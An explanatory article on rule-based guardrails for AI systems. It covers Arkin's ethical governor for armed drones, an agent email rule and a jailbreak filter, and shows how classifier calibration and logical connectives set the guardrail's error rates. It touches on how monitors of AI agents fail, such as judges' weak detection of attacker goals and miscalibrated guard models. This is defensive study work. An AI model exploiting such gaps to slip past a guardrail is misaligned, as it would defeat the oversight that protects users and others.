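# Rule-based guardrails that depend on the calibration of upstream classifiers

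## How a rule-based guardrail gets its facts

A rule-based guardrail is software that checks each action an AI system proposes against a fixed set of written rules before the action takes effect. Each rule is a logical condition, such as blocking an action if one fact holds or permitting it only if another does. Engineers have built or proposed such guardrails for armed drones, automated cars, and language-model agents that send email and move money on a user's behalf. These guardrails are appealing partly because a person can read the rules and a computer will apply them the same way every time.

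A rule-based guardrail applies its rules to *predicates*, which are statements it treats as true or false, such as "the target is near a hospital" or "this email contains personal data". Often a machine-learning model, the *upstream classifier*, determines whether a predicate counts as true. The *gate*, the component that applies the rules, uses that answer to permit the action, block it or escalate it to a person. Logic guarantees only that the gate's conclusion follows from the facts it receives, so a wrong answer from the classifier can still lead to a wrong decision. The failure rate of the whole guardrail therefore depends heavily on the classifier, including its calibration, which is roughly how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

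### The ethical governor

An early and unusually explicit example is the ethical governor, a prototype built in 2009 by Ronald Arkin's robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology with US Army funding. It sits between the part of a simulated armed drone that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. It is meant to suppress any strike that would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may and must shoot. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes it as largely a "bolt-on component" and traces the name to James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe bounds.

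Suppose the drone's sensors pick up a group of people. The perception system assigns this candidate target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty λ. Mission planners set a threshold τ for each class before takeoff. If λ falls below τ, the drone may not engage, though it can manoeuvre to get a better look. If λ clears τ, an evidence generator combines the perception output with mission data, such as the boundaries of the zones where the drone may fire, and produces logical assertions, such as that the target is discriminated (the designers' term for "identified with enough certainty"), is inside the kill zone, or is close to a medical facility. The rules operate on these assertions rather than on λ, so a target that barely cleared τ yields the same assertion of discrimination as one with λ at 0.99.

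The governor then runs its tests in a fixed order for every action the drone proposes, but only while the drone has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility. It first checks whether the target is sufficiently discriminated. It then checks that every prohibition is false. After that, it checks that at least one obligation is true, because under this design permission alone is not enough reason to shoot. Finally, a collateral damage estimator searches for a combination of weapon and release position whose expected harm is acceptable given the target's importance, and the strike does not go ahead if the search finds none.

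One of the prohibitions protects cultural property, a category that covers buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. Its logical form is:

`TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`

The prohibition blocks a strike when both halves are true. The combinations come out as follows.

| Target discriminated? | Near a landmark? | Prohibition | Separate discrimination test | Result |
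|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Triggers | Passes | No strike |
| Yes | No | Silent | Passes | Go on to the other rules |
| No | Yes | Silent | Fails | No strike |
| No | No | Silent | Fails | No strike |

If perception misses a shrine next to the target, the true situation belongs in the top row, but the assertions put it in the row below, so the prohibition isn't triggered. The interpreter has evaluated the rule correctly, but the strike goes ahead unless another rule blocks it.

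In the bottom half of the table, the target is undiscriminated, which also makes the conjunction false. The prohibition by itself therefore does not block bombing unidentified people beside a cathedral. Only the separate test at the top of the algorithm does. This works in the governor, but the prohibition is safe only when used with that test. If an engineer copied the list of prohibitions into another system without the test, the rule would stop applying when the evidence about the target is weakest.

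Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in a simulator. In one scenario, a drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside a kill zone. The scenario is loosely based on a real event. *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014) cites a 2006 news report that the military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. To test the governor's restraint, the team set the drone's underlying controller to attack any enemy it discriminated. The assertions included that the target was discriminated, was inside the kill zone and was close to a cultural landmark, in this case the cemetery. The prohibition triggered, the governor suppressed the attack, and a notice to the human commander identified the constraint responsible.

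The other scenario placed an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. No rule prohibited engaging the convoy itself, and an obligation to engage enemy convoys was in force, so the estimator began searching for a weapon release position. It rejected positions from which the blast would damage the hospital and chose one that spared both buildings, although the people in the taxi might die. The calculation used hypothetical weapon data.

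In both runs, the logic worked as its designers intended, but it had correct facts to work with, because neither run included a misidentified target or an unnoticed building. Arkin and colleagues explicitly assume that accurate target discrimination, with measures of its uncertainty, is achievable, though they call it "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* lists better perceptual algorithms among the "daunting problems remaining". His 2014 slides still list automatically telling combatants from noncombatants, and recognising that a target has surrendered, as open research questions. Everything in the design downstream of perception depends on the assumption that accurate discrimination is achievable. Whether that assumption can hold on a real battlefield is a separate dispute.

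Briggs's *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* makes this complaint about machine ethics in general, arguing that even a perfect ethical reasoner will act wrongly if its inputs are wrong. In his thought experiment, a robot's only rule is that it must not knock over a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The operator orders it to knock down a red tower that belongs to somebody else, and the robot refuses. The operator then says that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, and the robot knocks it down. A more sceptical robot trusts its own sensors, but it knocks the tower down when the operator says that the owner has given it to him. Both robots follow their rule given what they have been told. Unlike the drone scenarios, Briggs's example also includes the possibility that the person supplying a fact is lying.

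### An email rule and its errors

Guards around AI agents have much the same structure. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, follows an assistant that can send email and transfer money under three rules. It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list. It must never let the day's transfers to any one recipient exceed a cap. Once the user revokes access, it must send nothing further. Enforcing the cap takes addition and a clock that the designers trust, and enforcing the revocation takes a stored record that it happened. The email rule is a mixture:

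`BLOCK if ContainsPersonalData AND NOT RecipientApproved`

Software can check exactly whether the recipient is on the list. Deciding whether a message contains personal data requires interpreting its meaning, and Ray leaves that to a fallible judge, which acts as the upstream classifier here.

The judge gives each message a *score*, a number that people often read as the probability that the predicate is true. The predicate counts as true when the score reaches a *threshold*. Say the threshold is 0.5, and the assistant drafts a message to an unapproved address about "the patient in bed four whose husband runs the bakery". There is no name or phone number in it, and the judge scores it 0.3. The predicate is true and the judge's answer is false, which makes this a *miss*. Had the judge given 0.7 to a message containing nothing but a product code that resembled a phone number, the error would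 have been a *false alarm*. In Ray's notation, with s for the score and θ for the threshold, the two rates are:

- miss rate: β = P(s < θ, given that the predicate is true)
- false-alarm rate: α = P(s ≥ θ, given that the predicate is false)

These are errors of the classifier. The gate can make two errors of its own. A *wrongful permission* lets through an action that the rules forbid on the true facts, and a *wrongful block* stops an action that they allow. In the message about the patient, the miss leads to a wrongful permission. If the same message went to an approved recipient, the miss would have no effect, because the rule permits the email whatever the judge's answer. A miss can also cause a wrongful block. If the governor's perception fails to identify a legitimate target, the outer test stops a strike that the rules would have allowed. Whether a miss is dangerous therefore depends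 on where the predicate appears in the rule.

Ray proves that a gate whose predicates are always correct can enforce a large class of rules without wrongly permitting or blocking any action. The class consists of safety policies that the gate's memory can keep track of. A safety policy is a rule whose every violation shows up at a definite point in the sequence of actions. The daily cap and the revocation rule both belong to this class. But the theorem assumes that the predicates are correct, and nobody can guarantee that for "contains personal data".

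Ray also tested 23 judges, including open and closed language models and dedicated guard models, on a related task. Each scored the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. Ninety-seven were ordinary user tasks and 35 were an attacker's goals. The judges' ranking quality (AUROC) ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even the best judge would put about one such pair in seven in the wrong order, which makes it hard to treat a judge's answer as a fact. The instructions lacked the surrounding context that a deployed judge would normally have, so these figures don't show how well a judge would do in a working email filter.

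### A filter built from thresholds

In the email rule, only one of the two predicates needs a classifier. *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) describes a filter in which every predicate is a thresholded score. The filter, now called ConceptGuard, is meant to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a language model into giving harmful answers. It draws on the model's internal activity, which a small network called a sparse autoencoder re-describes as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Aswal and Hudelot trained a sparse autoencoder on a small Llama model and got 8,192 features. Most were almost never active, and many of the others responded to boilerplate, such as the word "here" in a stock opening phrase. That left 134 that responded to meaningful content, such as talk of crime and evading the police.

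Each of the 134 has its own threshold τ<sub>r</sub>. The predicate for feature r is true when the feature's activation exceeds τ<sub>r</sub>, and false otherwise. The general rule joins predicates by AND within a clause and joins the clauses by OR:

`BLOCK if (A AND B) OR (C AND D AND E) OR ...`

The test set had 250 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones. A rule that blocked a prompt when any of the 134 features was active (OR) caught 92.8% of the harmful prompts but also blocked 91.2% of the safe ones, which makes it nearly useless. A rule that required all 134 to be active (AND) blocked nothing. The best compromise required at least eight features to be active on the same token (a word or piece of a word). It blocked 78.8% of the harmful prompts and 21.6% of the safe ones, which is probably too many for practical use. Llama Guard 3 1B, a model that Meta trained to spot unsafe content, blocked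 39.2% of the harmful prompts and none of the safe ones. Aswal and Hudelot searched for the best threshold setting for each rule separately, so the comparison between OR and AND is not quite like for like, and picking the best settings may overstate how well the rules work.

Each ConceptGuard predicate checks whether a feature's activation inside the model exceeds τ<sub>r</sub>. That comparison has a definite answer, but an active feature is only evidence that the prompt is harmful, so the predicate still involves a judgement. The evidence is sometimes imprecise, since every one of the 134 features responded strongly to prompts from several categories of harm.

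### Facts to look up and facts to judge

The useful distinction is between predicates that software can look up or compute from trusted records and predicates that require judgment. A rule's wording does not always show which kind it uses. "Near a cultural landmark" is a distance calculation if the cemetery is on the mission map, but a recognition problem if the drone's camera has to find it. Looked-up facts can also be wrong, since maps omit shrines and lists of approved recipients go out of date. These are errors in a record that a person can inspect and correct, and they do not involve a score or threshold.

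In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) sorted the safety and security requirements of three AI agent benchmarks by whether ordinary program code could enforce them. The benchmarks cover customer service, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), and all but five of those 93 needed only simple, lightweight checks. A typical check, run before an airline agent cancels a ticket, is `user == ticket.user`. Such a rule needs no classifier, but Hong and colleagues found that benchmarks often leave even rules this basic to the agent's own model.

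The 74% figure describes rules that somebody had already tried to make checkable, for agents with narrow jobs. The share is probably a good deal lower for a general-purpose assistant. Of the 80 agent benchmarks in the wider review, 61% had no stated safety or security requirements, and another 24% stated only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining unsafe. Two of the three rulebooks came from the few benchmarks with checkable rules, and a language model wrote the third when asked for verifiable rules.

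The requirements left over after the exact checks concerned tone, not making things up, following steps in order, and common sense. One customer-service rule tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it, so someone or something has to decide what counts as explicit. Hong and colleagues note that a designer can sometimes remove such a predicate by rewriting the rule. Their example blocks the compensation tools until the user's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". This version needs no judge, but it also turns away a passenger who writes "I want my money back", so the error now comes from the rule's wording instead of the classifier.

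## What it means for a classifier to be calibrated

When a predicate needs judgment, the gate has only a score to go on. A designer who sets a threshold of 0.95 usually means to accept the predicate when it is at least 95% likely to be true, and that works only if the scores behave like probabilities. A classifier is *calibrated* when they do: of the cases it scores 0.9, nine in ten are true. With S for the score and Y = 1 when the predicate is true, the requirement is that, for every score s,

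`P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s`

The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a 1920 table of 123 rain forecasts. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts that gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain (53%), so those forecasts were slightly too low. A single rainy day after a 45% forecast would not have shown this, because calibration is a property of many cases taken together. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) stresses that calibration is also local to a data distribution, so a model that grades answers may be calibrated on maths problems but badly miscalibrated on summaries.

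### Expected calibration error

Few cases share exactly the same score, so evaluators sort cases into bins of similar scores and compare each bin's mean score with the share of its cases that are true. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases n<sub>m</sub> out of N:

`ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |share true in bin m − mean score in bin m|`

Silva Filho and colleagues work through an invented example with 30 cases, 10 of them true.

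| Scores in bin | Cases | Mean score | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| above 0.2, to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| above 0.4, to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| above 0.6, to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| above 0.8, to 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.19. Many papers instead compute ECE on the classifier's confidence in whichever answer it favours, so a score of 0.1 counts as 0.9 confidence in "false". This can give a different ECE for the same classifier. The version in the table is the right one for a gate, because the gate's rules depend on whether a particular predicate is true.

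Calibration is separate from ranking quality. Suppose 3% of an assistant's messages contain personal data and the judge scores every message 0.03. The judge is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but no threshold can separate the messages with personal data from the rest, because it flags either every message or none. Now suppose another judge gives 0.6 to every message with personal data and 0.4 to every other message. Its ranking is perfect (an AUROC of 1), but its scores are far from the true frequencies of 100% and 0%. Afrin and Shihab state that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, so a classifier that ranks well can have excellent or terrible calibration.

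A classifier can be accurate and still be poorly calibrated. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured an ECE of 34.9% on jailbreak prompts for a guard model whose F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, was 92.8%.

### What calibration gives a rule

Suppose a rule permits an action only if some predicate is true, and the gate accepts the predicate when its score is at least τ. If the scores are calibrated, a case with score s is false with probability 1 − s. The error rate among accepted cases is then the average of 1 − s over those cases, and since each of them scores at least τ, the average cannot exceed 1 − τ:

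`P(Y = 0 | S ≥ τ) = E[1 − S | S ≥ τ] ≤ 1 − τ`

*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) gives the same result in terms of precision, the share of accepted claims that are true. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) proves a two-sided version. If a classifier answers "true" or "false" only when its calibrated confidence reaches a set level, it will be right in at least that share of its answers.

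For the ethical governor, calibrated certainties and τ = 0.95 would mean that at most 5% of the targets that pass the discrimination test are misidentified. But suppose the accepted targets all score about 0.95 and are correctly identified only 80% of the time. Then 200 of every 1,000 accepted targets are misidentified instead of 50. The threshold in the mission file is still 0.95, and nothing in the rules or their output would reveal the difference.

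In the email rule, the dangerous cases are the ones below the threshold τ. With calibrated scores, the share of those messages that contain personal data equals their average score, which is less than τ. This doesn't limit the miss rate, which is the share of all messages containing personal data that the gate lets through. Suppose that, of 10,000 messages to unapproved recipients, 9,900 score 0.01 and 100 score 0.9, all perfectly calibrated. About 189 contain personal data, 99 in the low group and 90 in the high one. With a threshold of 0.5, only 1% of the messages let through contain personal data, but the gate misses 99 of the 189, more than half. Catching most of the messages that contain personal data also requires a classifier that is good at ranking them above the rest.

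### What a low ECE can miss

ECE averages over all cases, while a gate's errors come from the cases on one side of a threshold. In the table above, a gate with a threshold of 0.7 would accept nine cases with a mean score of 0.81, but only four of them are true. The gap between the mean score and the fraction of true cases is therefore 0.37 among accepted cases, about twice the ECE.

The gap between scores and outcomes among accepted cases can be much larger than the ECE when the gate accepts few cases. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) derive a bound implying that this gap can be as large as the ECE divided by the share of cases accepted. If ECE is 0.02 and the gate accepts 4% of cases, the gap could be 0.5, and cases scored 0.95 could be true 45% of the time. Their alternative, Cutoff Calibration Error, averages Y − S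 over all cases, counting those outside a chosen score range as zero, and takes the largest absolute value across all possible ranges. It suits threshold decisions better, and they prove that it can be estimated efficiently from data, whereas ECE is fundamentally hard to estimate when scores vary continuously. The gap among accepted cases can still be as large as the Cutoff Calibration Error divided by the share accepted, so it is sensible to measure the gap above the gate's own threshold directly.

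The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Regrouping the same 30 cases into two equal-width bins lowers it from 0.19 to 0.15, and putting them all in one bin lowers it to 0.09. This happens because scores that are too high and scores that are too low cancel within a bin.

The same cancellation happens between groups of cases. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a decision model called Jev as a detector of misbehaviour by AI systems. Jev's ECE was only 0.047 when pooled over all the benchmarks, but the median within single benchmarks was 0.168, compared with about 0.074 expected from sampling noise alone if the scores were perfectly calibrated. Jev ranked cases well inside each benchmark (median AUROC 0.905), but its average score was typically about 12 percentage points away from the benchmark's actual share of positives. Anyone who relied on the pooled figure when deploying Jev on a single kind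 of task would be misled.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can also be low when a judge fails to detect a rare predicate. If 1% of messages contain personal data and a judge scores every message 0, its ECE is only 0.01, although it misses every message that contains personal data.

### The Brier score and calibration within groups

The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average of (S − Y)², so lower is better, and a forecaster minimises it in expectation by reporting the true probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues explain how it splits into calibration loss, which comes from scores that don't match frequencies, and refinement loss, which comes from giving the same score to true and false cases. Suppose half of a set of messages contain personal data. A judge that always outputs 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25, while a calibrated judge that gives 0.9 to half of the messages and 0.1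 to the rest gets 0.09. Both have an ECE of zero, so only the Brier score distinguishes them. It is not much help with rare predicates, because the judge that scores everything 0 when 1% of messages are sensitive gets 0.01, which looks excellent.

Neither number guarantees anything about a particular group of cases. Out of concern for fairness, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a stronger requirement, *multicalibration*, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. Their example is a lender that assigns every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying. The predictions are perfectly calibrated over the community, but its creditworthy members still can't get a loan. Multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated, up to a tolerance α, within every group in a specified family of groups, which may overlap. The family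 might contain every group defined by a combination of four attributes.

The requirement matters for guardrails because a rule uses the classifier's scores only on the cases it selects. The email rule depends on the judge only when a recipient is unapproved, so the scores have to be calibrated on messages to unapproved recipients. A low ECE over all of the assistant's mail is weak evidence of that, because most of the mail may go to colleagues.

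Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that an algorithm can adjust an existing predictor to be multicalibrated without making it less accurate in squared error. The main difficulty is getting enough labelled data. Their simplest bound on the number of labelled cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but with the sixth power of 1/α and of 1/γ, where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Under that bound, halving the smallest group multiplies the labels needed by 64. They also prove a better bound, but a designer should still expect to choose a few groups that matter to the rules. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) adds that full multicalibration becomes practically infeasible when a classifier chooses among more than a few classes. This matters less for a yes-or-no predicate than for a system that sorts targets into many types.

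### Recalibrating a classifier

Engineers can often repair calibration without retraining the classifier. They use labelled cases held out from training to learn a function that maps the classifier's scores to better-calibrated ones, then apply that function to every later score. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compares several such methods and assumes throughout that the held-out cases come from the same distribution as the cases the classifier is later used on.

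*Temperature scaling* adjusts scores using a single number, the temperature T. The engineer first converts each score S, which lies between 0 and 1, into its logit, z = ln(S / (1 − S)), which can be a number of any size. The engineer then divides every logit by T, converts the results back into scores, and picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out cases. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct answer, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. A T of about 2.12 turns a score of 0.95 into 0.80, which is the correction needed for the targets in the earlier example. It also turns 0.05 into 0.20 and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

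Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it can work with very little data. When Afrin and Shihab moved language-model judges from one kind of task to another, temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for Platt scaling fitted on the old task.

*Platt scaling* adds a shift. The new score is σ(az + b), where σ turns a logit back into a score, and the engineer again chooses a and b by log loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that for two classes, temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0. The shift matters when all the scores are too high or all are too low, which temperature scaling can't correct. John Platt, who devised the method, also softened the labels to reduce overfitting. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) gives the target for true cases as (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) instead of 1, and for false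 cases as 1 / (N₋ + 2) instead of 0, where N₊ and N₋ count the true and false cases. With ten true cases the target is 0.92, which keeps the fit from pushing scores toward 1 on the basis of only ten examples.

Platt scaling fits only two parameters, which suits scarce data but limits it to one family of curves. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that applying Platt's curve directly to probabilities, without first converting them to logits, fails to correct overconfidence and can miscalibrate scores that were already calibrated. Rossellini and colleagues describe a case in which Platt scaling leaves a Cutoff Calibration Error that no amount of data removes.

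*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. The engineer sorts the held-out cases from lowest to highest score and gives each a starting value equal to its label, 0 or 1. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the engineer replaces both with their average, and repeats this until the values never decrease. Labels of 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Rossellini and colleagues prove a finite-sample bound on the method's Cutoff Calibration Error, but it needs more data than the other methods, and *Labels in Extremes* (2024) cautions that it overfits small samples. Overfitting could hurt a gate, because in this example just two true cases at the top were enough to produce a score of 1, which clears any threshold.

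The choice of method may not matter much with a reasonable amount of data. Guo and colleagues had 872 held-out sentences for a two-class task, judging whether sentences from film reviews were positive. Temperature scaling cut ECE from 6.6% to 1.8%, and isotonic regression cut it to 1.7%. None of the three methods can make a classifier better at telling true cases from false ones. Recalibrating the weakest of Ray's judges, with an AUROC of 0.66, would probably move most of its scores towards the prevalence, and few would then reach a strict threshold.

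### Does a hard gate need calibrated scores?

An engineer might object that a gate only compares a score with a threshold, so it doesn't matter whether 0.95 means 95%. If cases scored 0.99 or more turn out to be true 95% of the time, an engineer who wants that rate could set the threshold at 0.99. On this view, the gate only needs an operating point with acceptable miss and false-alarm rates.

This is right for a gate with one rule and one fixed threshold, provided someone checks the threshold on labelled cases from deployment. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, shows how to do the check. Whoever runs it counts the cases the threshold accepts and the errors among them, then computes a Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard upper limit on an error rate given a sample. For a single threshold chosen in advance, 59 accepted cases with no errors are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence,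 that the true error rate among accepted cases is below 5%. The calculation uses the score only to select cases. It requires future cases to come from the same population as the labelled ones, and anyone who tries many thresholds has to use a stricter bound for each.

Setting a threshold without the bound is risky. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) set thresholds for two models that had to recognise when none of the offered answers fitted. Each threshold wrongly rejected at most 5% of the calibration cases, but on new cases from a task about emotions, one model wrongly rejected 5.8%. The overshoot is small, but the calibration set had only 60 cases and the 5% limit included no margin. Ranking quality, measured by AUROC, also did not determine how many cases a threshold caught. On a question-sorting task, the models had similar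 AUROCs (0.865 and 0.846), yet their thresholds caught 33.9% and 45.0% of the cases they should have rejected.

The objection fails if misses become more harmful or the predicate becomes more common, because the tuned threshold is then no longer the right one. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that the engineer has to repeat the tuning after every such change. With calibrated scores, the engineer can calculate a new threshold from how harmful each kind of error now is. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, show that when scores are miscalibrated, the best threshold differs from the one this calculation gives. A change in prevalence alone also has a simple correction in principle, but it isn't reliable in practice. When *Just Ask Jev* applied an automatic correction that used no labels, detection got worse.

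Rules also change, and a threshold tuned for one rule may not suit another. Suppose a designer tunes the personal-data judge for a rule that blocks emails, and later adds a rule that deletes a file only if it contains personal data. The dangerous error was a miss in the email rule but is a false alarm in the deletion rule, so the old threshold is probably far too low for deletion. If a rule needs the chance that two predicates are both true, the gate has to combine their scores. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 gives 0.81, which is the correct chance only if predicates scored 0.9 are true nine times in ten and the two predicates are independent.

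## How classifier errors pass through logical rules

The logical connectives (NOT, AND and OR) between a predicate and the decision determine whether a miss or a false alarm makes the guardrail allow something it should block.

### NOT, AND and OR

Under the simplest rule, "permit if A", a false alarm on A causes a wrongful permission and a miss causes a wrongful block. NOT swaps these effects, so under "permit if NOT A" a miss causes a wrongful permission. "Block if A" is equivalent to "permit if NOT A", which is why a miss was the dangerous error in the email rule.

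AND and OR don't change the direction of a classifier error, but they do change how many errors it takes to make the rule's output wrong. The table assumes that the gate receives the correct value for every other predicate.

| Rule | Wrongful permission | Wrongful block |
|---|---|---|
| Permit if A | False alarm on A | Miss on A |
| Permit if NOT A | Miss on A | False alarm on A |
| Permit if A AND B | False alarm on every condition that is false | Miss on either condition |
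| Permit if A OR B | False alarm on either condition | Miss on every condition that is true |

For a longer rule, an engineer can count the NOTs that apply to a predicate, treating "block if" as one of them. If the count is even, false alarms on that predicate cause wrongful permissions, and if it is odd, misses do. Some predicates have an even count in one part of a rule and an odd count in another, as patient data does in "permit if the message has patient data and is encrypted, or has no patient data and the recipient is approved". A miss on patient data lets an unencrypted record go to an approved recipient, and a false alarm lets an encrypted message without patient data go to an unapproved one. Moving the threshold on such a predicate reduces one kind of wrongful permission but increases the other.

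### A worked example

Consider a rule for an armed drone:

`PERMIT only if TargetDiscriminated AND NOT ProtectedSiteNear`

Together, the ethical governor's discrimination test and landmark prohibition permit lethal force only when the target has been discriminated and no protected site is near. A false alarm on "target discriminated" or a miss on "protected site near" can therefore cause the governor to permit force it should have blocked.

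Suppose perception wrongly accepts 2% of the targets it should reject and fails to accept 10% of those it should accept. Suppose also that the site detector misses 8% of nearby protected sites and reports a site in 5% of places that have none. Assume for now that errors on the two predicates are independent. A strike can be forbidden in three ways, each with its own rate of being wrongly permitted.

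| True situation | What opens the gate | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not discriminated, no site near | False alarm on the target, correct reading of the site | 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9% |
| Discriminated, site near | Correct reading of the target, miss on the site | 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2% |
| Not discriminated, site near | False alarm on the target, miss on the site | 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.16% |

The gate also blocks 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5% of the strikes that the rule allows.

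The overall wrongful-permission rate depends on the mix of forbidden cases. If 1,000 forbidden proposals include 700 undiscriminated targets in open country, 250 genuine targets beside a protected site and 50 undiscriminated targets beside one, the gate permits about 31 of them. If there are instead 250 undiscriminated targets in open country and 700 genuine targets beside a protected site, it permits about 55, although neither classifier has changed. A test set of mostly open-country cases would therefore make the gate look safer than it is in a city.

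The wrongful-permission rate beside protected sites is 7.2% rather than 8% because perception sometimes fails to accept a genuine target, which stops the strike anyway. A worse target classifier would lower this rate further but wrongly block more strikes, so the wrongful-permission rate means little without the wrongful-block rate. For example, if perception missed half of all genuine targets, the wrongful-permission rate would fall to 4%, but the gate would block more than half of the strikes that the rules permit.

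### The Fréchet bounds

The multiplications in the table are valid only if the errors are independent, and fog could easily cause both at once. Even without independence, the separate rates limit how often two things can happen together. Adding P(A) and P(B) counts the cases where both are true twice, so

`P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)`

The left side cannot exceed 1, so P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. It also cannot be negative. And since every case where both are true is a case where A is true and a case where B is true, it cannot exceed the smaller of the two probabilities. Together these give the Fréchet bounds:

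`max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))`

The same reasoning gives the bounds for OR:

`max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))`

They are named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, though they were already implicit in George Boole's work on logic.

If two facts are each 90% likely to be true, each is false in ten of every 100 cases. Both are true in 90 cases if they are false in the same ten, and in 80 if they are never false together. The probability that both are true is therefore between 80% and 90%, and it is 81% only if the facts are independent.

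If two detectors each miss 10% of hazards, the share that both miss can be anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on how much their misses overlap. It is 1% only if the misses are independent.

Assuming independence gives an estimate near the bottom of the range in both examples. That estimate is cautious when two facts must both hold before the gate permits an action, but optimistic when two detectors back each other up, because the true figure could be ten times higher.

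In the drone example, the wrongful-permission rate for an undiscriminated target beside a protected site is 0.16% if the classifiers' errors are independent, but could be anywhere from 0% to 2% if they are not. The range is also 0% to 2% for an undiscriminated target in open country, and it is 0% to 8% for a genuine target beside a protected site. So if the stated error rates hold in each kind of case, the gate permits at most 8% of forbidden strikes, whatever the mix of cases and however the errors coincide. The wrongful-block rate is between 10% and 15%.

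Ray proves the same bounds for a gate that blocks an action when any of several judges flags it. An action that violates every predicate the judges check gets through only if all of them miss it, so the gate's miss rate is at most the lowest miss rate of any judge. Its wrongful-block rate is between the highest individual false-alarm rate and the sum of all the false-alarm rates. If three judges each miss 10% of violations and raise false alarms on 5% of permitted actions, the gate misses between 0% and 10% of violations and wrongly blocks between 5% and 15% of permitted actions. If their errors were independent, it would miss 0.1% and wrongly block 14.3%. Misses happen on forbidden actions and false alarms on permitted ones, so the overlap among misses does not determine the overlap among false alarms.

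As a rule gains conditions, the probability that they are all true can fall within a wider range. If ten facts are each 90% likely, the probability that all ten are true can be anywhere from 0% to 90%, and is 35% if they are independent.

### Calibrated parts can make an uncalibrated whole

Calibrating each classifier does not narrow these ranges. Suppose a judge gives every message a score of 0.5 for "names a customer" and 0.5 for "states an account balance". Both scores are perfectly calibrated in any office where half the messages name a customer and half state a balance. In one such office, the messages that name a customer are exactly those that state a balance, so the probability that a message does both is 0.5. In another, every message does exactly one of the two, so the probability is 0. Offices with a partial overlap fall in between. The judge's scores are the same in every office,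 so no formula that uses only those two scores can be right in all of them. Multiplying the scores gives 0.25, which is correct only if the predicates are independent.

Calibration survives NOT. If a score S is calibrated for a predicate, 1 − S is calibrated for its negation. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) shows that calibration also survives OR for mutually exclusive events, in the sense that the predictions still add up to the right number of events. For example, if a vehicle cannot be both a tank and a truck, adding its two scores and totaling the sums over all vehicles gives the correct number that are one or the other, though the sum can be too high for some vehicles and too low for others.

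The result for NOT holds only if the gate calculates 1 − S, because asking the model the negated question can give a different number. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, reports that the sum of Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times the noise between repeated calls. Jev's documentation once showed a question and its negation with probabilities that added up to 1.19. With a sum like that and a threshold of 0.5, a gate could conclude that a message both does and does not contain personal data.

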